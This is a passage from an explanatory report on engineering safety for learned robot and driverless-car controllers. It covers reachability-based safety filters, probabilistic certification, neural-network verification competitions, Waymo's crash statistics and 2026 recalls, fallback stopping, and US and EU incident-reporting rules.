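The calculation finds the worst moment under each policy and keeps the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V(s) is negative, even the best policy ends in failure, so s is in the losing set.

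For a robot driving straight at a wall, the best policy is to brake immediately, and the value is easy to work out. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. In general, for speed v, delay t, braking a and distance d to the wall,

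V = d − (vt + v²/2a).

A robot one metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second has a value of −0.4 and will hit the wall. At 1 metre per second it needs only 0.45 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the wall.

Few problems have such a short formula, so a program usually has to calculate V on a grid. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 values for each quantity, distance and speed give 10,000 grid points, but six quantities give a trillion. Kresse and colleagues point out that no algorithm can calculate the losing set exactly in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. Practical tools therefore calculate a set that is certain to contain the losing set, which means they treat some harmless states as dangerous.

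### A filter around the policy

A safety filter uses this boundary to override the learned policy. The simplest kind lets the policy act until a violation is imminent, then switches to a fallback action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for a robot hand. Smoother versions start adjusting the policy's actions as the system nears the boundary.

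Suppose the robot's filter checks every 0.1 seconds. Before it passes on a command to continue at 2 metres per second, it calculates where the robot will be at the next check, 0.2 metres ahead. The robot must still have 1.4 metres left at that point, so the filter starts braking once the gap is less than 1.6 metres.

At each check, if the robot can still stop, the filter passes on an action only if the robot will also be able to stop at the next check. Otherwise, the filter brakes. So a robot that starts outside the losing set stays outside it, even if the policy commands full speed at every step, and proving this doesn't require understanding the neural network.

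People are harder to deal with than walls because they move. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 3.2 metres away. The person may still walk into the robot, but only after it has stopped.

The filter also needs a safe fallback. Braking works in front of a wall but may be the wrong response in the middle of a road.

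### When the braking figure is wrong

According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the calculation applies to specified dynamics, actuator limits and assumptions about disturbances. If one of these is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't guarantee how the real robot will behave.

Suppose the engineers assumed braking of 2 metres per second squared, but the pavement is wet. The robot begins its emergency stop 1.4 metres from the wall, as calculated:

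| Actual braking (m/s²) | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.40 m | Stops in time |
| 1.8 | 1.51 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 1.5 | 1.73 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 | 2.40 m | 1.4 m/s |

If the braking figure is too optimistic by 10%, the robot hits the wall at nearly a third of its original speed. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance, so a small shortfall in distance leaves it with a lot of speed.

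Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tested a similar error in simulation. They calculated the safe starting conditions for a car following another, assuming it could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated it braking at 3 metres per second squared. The cars collided from about one in 118 of the supposedly safe starting conditions.

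That rate is low for such a large error because the team drew starting conditions evenly from the whole safe set, and the failures were all in a small region near its boundary. A filter that intervenes as late as possible lets the policy drive up to the boundary. If the policy often does so, a robot with the wrong braking figure would fail much more often than an even sample suggests. Engineers should therefore use the worst braking they expect on the robot's routes, with worn tyres and a full load, and accept that the robot will sometimes stop earlier than necessary.

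The boundary can also be wrong. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, explain that a program has to recalculate V whenever the obstacles change, which takes too long for a moving robot. A neural network can learn to estimate V for many arrangements of obstacles, but it can overestimate or underestimate V, so it may label a losing state as safe without any warning. They designed and trained their network so that its remaining errors would tend to be cautious. On a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, it had markedly lower collision rates than the methods they compared it with, but this does not guarantee safety.

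### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A weaker guarantee, which He and colleagues call provable probabilistic safety, allows some failures but limits their probability, whereas deterministic safety allows none. For driverless cars, they suggest a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, which half of the respondents to a survey found acceptable.

They propose dividing the scenarios in two. Engineers first identify a region that they can prove safe in every case, for instance ordinary driving among road users who obey the rules. They then estimate the failure probability in the remaining scenarios and show that

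estimate + sampling error + robot error + surroundings error < the accepted limit.

The sampling error arises because the team runs only a finite number of tests. The robot error covers differences between the simulated and real robots, and the surroundings error covers differences between the simulated and real streets.

Suppose the limit is 10 failures in 100,000 crossings and the tests give an estimate of 2. If the three errors could be as large as 1, 3 and 5, adding them to the estimate gives 11, so the robot does not qualify even though the estimate is only a fifth of the limit. More simulation would reduce only the sampling error. By the paper's calculation, proving a region safe doesn't reduce the other two errors either. He and colleagues suggest ways to measure them but describe the problem as unsolved, so their proposal is a research plan for now.

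Dietrich and colleagues tackled the sampling error. Their method gives a bound ε on the failure probability and a confidence of 1 − β, where β is the chance that an unlucky set of tests makes the bound too low. It uses importance sampling. A share α of the tests comes from a region where a model predicts failures, and the rest follow the natural frequencies, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). After N tests,

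ε = m + √(2v ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where m is the average of the weighted failures and v is their variance. If the model predicts failures well, v is small and the bound is close to the estimate.

They tried this on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres above the ground after its first second of flight. They used a million tests, with α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶.

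| | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Best estimate, from 100 million random tests | About 1.37% |
| New bound | 1.38% |
| Standard bound from random tests | 1.43% |

The new bound is much closer to the true value, but the drone still fails more than once in a hundred flights, and a precise bound does not make that failure rate acceptable.

The example is also easy, because a million random tests would include over 13,000 failures. For rarer failures, the last term of the formula sets a minimum number of runs. With the same α and β, certifying a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 400,000 runs even if none fail. Certifying the 1 in a billion per flight hour that regulators expect of aircraft takes about 40 billion. When no runs fail, the standard bound needs only about a third as many.

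Reducing β from one in 20 to one in a million only doubles the middle term, which is usually the main part of the margin. A report of 99.9999% confidence is therefore less impressive than it sounds, particularly as the figure covers bad luck in the choice of tests but not mistakes in how the drone was simulated.

### The case for proving every case

He and colleagues argue that deterministic proof takes too much computation and is too cautious for robots in complicated surroundings. Researchers who work on such proofs disagree about how much can be given up. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems, including robots.

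Fleet size is one argument for their view. In a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per crossing allows an average of ten failures a day, which nobody would accept if each failure could kill someone.

A probability bound also depends on how often each situation occurs. If teenagers discover that delivery robots stop for them and start jumping out as a joke, a situation that occurred in one crossing in 10,000 might occur in one in 100, and the old bound would no longer apply. The proof about stopping covers these encounters however often they happen, provided the teenagers don't exceed the assumed speed. He and colleagues accept part of this argument, recommending that designers assume the worst behaviour reasonably possible where people may react to the system or try to defeat its safety measures.

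Requiring a proof that covers every case can make a robot useless. The robot needs 7.4 metres of clear space to stop before a person running at 5 metres per second reaches it, so it would hardly ever move on a busy pavement. Its engineers could assume that people walk, slow the robot down, or accept a small probability of touching a runner.

Deterministic proof is the better choice for simple physical limits, such as speed and stopping distance, because engineers can measure the few quantities involved. For a harm such as misreading a traffic signal, nobody can list every image the camera might record, so a probability bound is the best guarantee available.

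### What verification tools can prove

Unlike a filter, which limits a policy from outside, formal verification tries to prove that the learned network's own output stays out of an unsafe set for every input in a stated set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Tools that work on large networks therefore usually calculate a range that is certain to contain the output.

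Suppose part of a network subtracts a number from itself. The answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each copy, from 0 to 1, will calculate a range from −1 to 1. If −0.5 counts as unsafe, the tool can't prove that the network is safe, even though it is. Any proof such a tool does report is reliable, apart from bugs in the tool.

An annual competition shows what these tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN.

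| Type of network | Adjustable values | What each proof covers | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A band of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
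| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table has over 100 million adjustable values, but each of its 18 proofs covers a single photograph and shows only that limited changes to the pixels leave the network's answer correct. For the indoor objects, the camera movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera shakes whenever the robot moves.

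The proofs that cover a whole range of behaviour are for networks with only a few inputs. The networks in the table have at most 13,000 adjustable values. The winner also solved all 32 problems about specially structured networks with up to 67 million adjustable values, but these networks had only two inputs, and many of their values were zero. The safety certificates in the table are learned functions, much like V, meant to identify states from which a controller can stay safe. Six of the 12 were wrong somewhere. The 12 include early versions as well as fine-tuned ones, so half is not a typical error rate, but the errors show why a learned filter needs checking.

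The tools can make mistakes too. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but false proofs would be hard to detect there because the designers of that set had removed most problems with a known counterexample. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other sets and one of the winner's answers. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second without a penalty. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

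Proving a property of one output is also not enough to prove that a robot is safe, because each action changes what the robot observes next. Kresse and colleagues' program starts with a box that contains every possible starting position and speed, works out the policy's action, and calculates boxes that contain every state the robot could reach by the next step. It then repeats the process. If no box ever touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe for as many steps as the program has checked. If all the new boxes also fit inside the previous ones, the robot is safe indefinitely. The method works well for policies that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each, but most robots' networks don't work this way.

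Language models, and the robots that use them, are far beyond these limits. Nobody can yet prove that a current language model will never issue a dangerous command. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. Proofs are possible only for sets of inputs with a simple structure. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for only the attention calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million adjustable values.

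### Why an update can need a new proof

A proof about a network depends on its exact weights. Retraining changes many weights at once, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new network is better. Engineers therefore have to verify safety again after every update, according to He and colleagues, who suggest importance sampling to keep up with frequent releases but know of no effective solution used in practice.

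Changing part of a policy that fails verification can take less work than retraining it. ReachECO, a method developed by Kresse and colleagues, makes such repairs. The mistake that made a collision unavoidable may have happened many steps earlier, so the program works backwards from the failure until it finds a step at which a different action would have led to safety. It then changes the policy's action only in the cells concerned. Because the new action leads the robot to different states, the program has to repeat the verification from the earliest step affected. The team used ReachECO to repair controllers for three simulated tasks, including following another car.

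A filter outside the policy may not need a new proof when the policy changes, because the proof about stopping holds whatever the policy commands. For a company that retrains continually, as Starship appears to, this is a strong reason to prove limits on the filter instead of the network.

The exception is an update that changes something the filter depends on. If the policy and the filter share a computer, a larger policy network might raise the reaction time from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A robot that begins its emergency stop 1.4 metres from a wall would then hit the wall at 0.9 metres per second. If the policy and the filter share an obstacle detector, retraining the detector also changes the filter. A learned filter may also depend directly on the policy. The robot hand's filter learned from a mixture of its own actions and the policy's, so a new policy could take the hand into states where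 the filter has had little training.

The shared detector matters most in a case like Tallinn. A filter that stops the robot from crossing on red would have to recognise a red light, which the robot apparently failed to do. A filter that stops it whenever radar detects an approaching vehicle would not depend on the traffic light, and engineers could leave that filter unchanged while they retrained the network that reads the lights.

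## Deciding whether to operate, restrict or withdraw

Test results, estimates and proofs are useful only if someone acts on them. An operator can let a robot run as before, restrict it by removing some roads, hours or weather conditions from its operational design domain, or withdraw it.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It splits a broad claim, such as "this delivery robot can safely cross roads in central Tallinn", into narrower claims that evidence can support or refute. In this invented example, the engineers know that their robot may misread a traffic light at night when the background is bright.

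| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| By day, the robot enters on red in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings | 30,000 daytime crossings, all checked on video, with no entry on red | One entry on red |
| If it misreads the light, it still waits for approaching vehicles | Track tests of a radar filter with a dummy bus | A vehicle that the radar detects too late |
| It never crosses a road after dark | A test of the time limit in every release | A crossing logged after sunset |

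Even one entry on red leaves the daytime claim unsupported, because 30,000 clean crossings are only just enough to support it with 95% confidence. One failure in that many crossings raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. To restore the claim, the engineers would need about 47,000 crossings with no more than one failure.

The operator should agree on the defeating findings in advance, because after an accident it will have commercial reasons to explain the accident away. The size of the response should depend on the finding. A crossing after sunset points to a fault in the time limit, and the robots could keep working by day while engineers correct it. If the radar detects vehicles too late, every crossing loses its backup, so the robots should stay off the roads.

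Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether to release a new version of its driving system, and it argues in its safety case that this process will reliably keep unsafe versions off the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the criteria, which include predicted collisions per million miles, compliance with road rules, improper stops, and how often the team still discovers new kinds of scene that could cause serious injury. The paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't check whether a particular release should have passed.

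### Two standards for "safe enough"

One common standard is that a driverless car should be no more dangerous on average than human drivers. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that engineers call this a positive risk balance. A second standard requires the car to be free of unreasonable risk in each known situation. Koopman's test in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* is whether the car behaves "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver" would in the same situation.

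A car can meet either standard and fail the other. It may have far fewer crashes than people do even though it ignores one type of sign. It may also handle every situation on its engineers' list with care but crash too often in situations that nobody listed.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call the choice between the two a false one and say a company needs both kinds of evidence. Koopman and Widen also want more than a good average. Their criteria include not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently.

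### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

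These rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, where average human drivers would have had about 1,023, and about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It takes the human rates from police records for the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The injury benchmark also includes an upward correction, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The true share may differ from city to city, but even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

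The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024. It found that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

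The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. Waymo puts its injury crashes 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. IIHS, which counted police-reportable crashes over an earlier period, found reductions of 35% and 71% respectively. The estimated reduction for a city therefore depends heavily on the type of crash, the period and the benchmark.

Neither comparison shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo reports no separate result for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would be one fatal crash per 90 million miles, roughly the rate at which people die on US roads.

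### Which human driver?

Critics object that average human driving is a low standard. Koopman (2024) points out that 28% of road deaths involve alcohol or other impairment, that 60-year-old drivers are about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds, and that the average car is about 12 years old. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes that a benchmark based on the average includes the worst drivers.

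Before release, Waymo tests against a stricter benchmark, a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. The company says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo's cars with old ones mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims that Waymo made with the insurer Swiss Re is fairly good evidence against this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

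### What the average leaves out

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) regards per-mile comparisons as stronger evidence than raw incident counts, but only for conditions that match the benchmark. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about how the cars behave in freeway construction zones. The crash total also leaves out cases where a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything.

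The comparison pools every software version since the service began. If an update introduced a fault last month, hundreds of millions of earlier miles would hide it.

Even a fault that injures people can be hard to detect in an average. If one fault had caused ten more injury crashes, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 to 192, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. According to Infobae, Koopman also argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

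Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same streets. Waymo doesn't claim that the record proves the cars are safe enough, and says the safety case should answer that question. The record is a good reason to run the service, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault uncorrected.

### Two recalls in 2026

Waymo had to make such decisions twice in the spring of 2026. Both times, it began with a limited restriction and imposed a broader one about a month later.

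On 11 April one of Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix. Five more such events followed on 19 April. A company committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes the events to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

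The flood recall began with an empty Waymo car in San Antonio on 20 April. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

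On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. A journalist's Waymo got stuck in water three times on one trip, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

| | Construction zones (26E035) | Floods (26E026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars recalled | 3,871 | 3,791 |
| What led to the first restriction | Six entries into closed zones | One car driving into deep water |
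| First restriction | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures | New limits based on weather and maps |
| What led to the second | Seven more entries in one day | Cars stuck in Atlanta, and forecasts of more storms |
| Second restriction | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had found and addressed the causes | Service suspended in six cities |
| Return to service | From 25 June, after a software update that began on 16 June | Within days in some cities, with the final software remedy still in development |

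The six cities were Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

Severity seems to have prompted the first flood restriction, since a passenger in the San Antonio car could have drowned. Waymo acted that day, after a single event. The construction-zone review began only after a cluster of events, nine days after the first car drove past the signs.

A restriction is more dependable if it doesn't rely on whatever went wrong. The early flood restriction depended on a warning arriving in time, so it could not protect a car from a flood that came before the alert. It would not cover a burst water main either, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to one. Suspending service in a whole city is crude, but it works even if the forecast misses the flood and the car fails to detect the water. Similarly, a car can keep off freeways using only its map,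 but to avoid closed lanes it must recognise them, which was the ability that had failed.

Waymo's return to the freeways was less successful. The June update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do to help. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that cars entered closed lanes 11 times and that they are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final remedy.

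The June update may still have corrected the faults it targeted, because a car can enter a closed lane for several reasons. Outsiders would need to know how many construction zones the cars had encountered to judge whether it did. If the cars had been entering one zone in 50, about 150 encounters without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 1,500 would show that it had fallen tenfold. While driverless cars are off the freeway, a company can gather those encounters only in simulation or with a person at the wheel. It would therefore be sensible for the company to return a few cars to the freeway, with a written limit on how many entries would lead it to withdraw them again.

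### When should an operator stand down?

Waymo restricted its cars after these events but declined to keep them off Austin's roads at school bus times. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when there is documented proof that its cars are breaking road rules, and whether people outside the company should take part in the decision.

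He proposes taking the situation out of the operational design domain until the company can show that its cars handle it. For school buses, the cars could avoid published bus stops at the scheduled times or carry safety drivers. He also suggests that states adopt a system like driving licence points, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop or restrict its service.

One reader replied under the post that a few rare faults might be acceptable if driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall. Waymo's figures partly support this. If Waymo withdrew its cars and people made the same trips in average human-driven ones, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles.

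This is a good argument against grounding an entire fleet because of a rare, minor fault. It is much weaker against a narrow restriction, which leaves most trips unaffected. The estimate of three crashes also assumes that passengers would switch to average drivers, but some would take a bus or stay at home.

Koopman is right to question whether the company should decide alone, because it would lose revenue by restricting the service, while other people bear much of the risk of continuing. A regulator or city could agree on a rule with the company before the service starts. For example, the rule might require a restriction immediately after one event that could easily have killed someone, or once less serious violations exceed a set number per thousand encounters. Waymo's response to the San Antonio flood would have complied with such a rule.

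### Why stopping is not always safe

Restrictions keep a robot out of most situations that it handles badly, but it will still get into some, and its parts will sometimes fail. Engineers therefore also have to design a fallback for when the robot can't continue normally, which is usually to stop.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car run by Cruise. The car should have stopped, but it rolled 20 feet (6 metres) to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Pulling over is often sensible because it takes a car out of traffic, but here it made the injury worse.

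In other places, stopping is dangerous. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in rising water may float away. During the Atlanta storm, the journalist's car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. Remote staff had to reverse it out, and did so again when it got stuck under a bridge. Favarò and colleagues therefore include improper stops in Waymo's release criteria, along with the delays they cause and the collisions they might contribute to.

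A robot can also prepare for a failure before it happens. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, ask how much harm a household robot would do if it failed at each point along its path. Their planner chooses the sequence of positions x₁, x₂, … that minimises

Σₜ [V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w Σⱼ Σᵢ P(eᵢ, rⱼ | failure at xₜ) × S(eᵢ, rⱼ)].

V is the penalty for moving from one position to the next. P is the chance that, if the robot fails at position xₜ, part rⱼ of the robot or its load harms a nearby person or object eᵢ. S is the severity of that harm, and w sets the weight given to harm relative to efficient movement. The formula leaves out the chance of failure itself, on the assumption that some failures are unavoidable and come without warning.

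For a dropped object, the team estimates P from how much the load, viewed from above, overlaps whatever is underneath it. If a load covering 100 square centimetres overlaps a 50-square-centimetre vase by 25 square centimetres, the overlap is a quarter of the load and half of the vase. The method uses the larger fraction, so P is 0.5. With a severity of 10, that position adds 5 to the expected harm.

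The team tested four paths for a simulated arm carrying an object across a table. They ran each path 60 times, and each run had a 25% chance of a drop.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total with w = 1 | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

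The method correctly identified the safest and the most harmful paths, but it rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, although path 1 did about eight times as much harm. With the weight w set to 1, the planner would choose path 2, the most harmful of the four, even though path 3 takes only 6% more movement and did a fourteenth of the harm. Any w above about 1.2 would rule out path 2, so the choice of weight matters as much as the formula.

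With about 15 drops per path, some of these differences may be due to chance. The team tested only dropped objects and set the severities by hand. They also acknowledge that their overlap calculation is too simple for real surroundings. The idea is still useful for choosing a fallback. If stopping in a freeway lane causes a serious crash one time in 100 and moving to the hard shoulder does so one time in 500, the car should move unless a person may be underneath it.

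### Duties to report and correct

Since 2021, the Standing General Order has required US companies that run driverless cars to report crashes to NHTSA. A crash generally means physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Until a 2025 amendment, this included a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

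The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS researchers also had to read each report to decide whether a person would have called the police. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Because the order covers crashes, a car that drives into a closed lane and out again without touching anything can go unreported.

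Recall law covers some of these cases, because a defect can require a recall before anyone is hurt. A manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA after deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April and notified the agency on Friday 1 May. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the final remedy. The manufacturer must then send eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. The five days start only when the company decides there is a defect, so a slow internal review also delays the public record.

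Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of the incident. For a learning agent, such changes would include overwriting the version that failed with a retrained one.

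These duties will have little practical effect for now. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Driverless cars fall mostly outside the Act because separate EU law governs vehicle approval.

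The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes as they learn. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in foreseeable ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator establish which version a robot was running when an accident happened.
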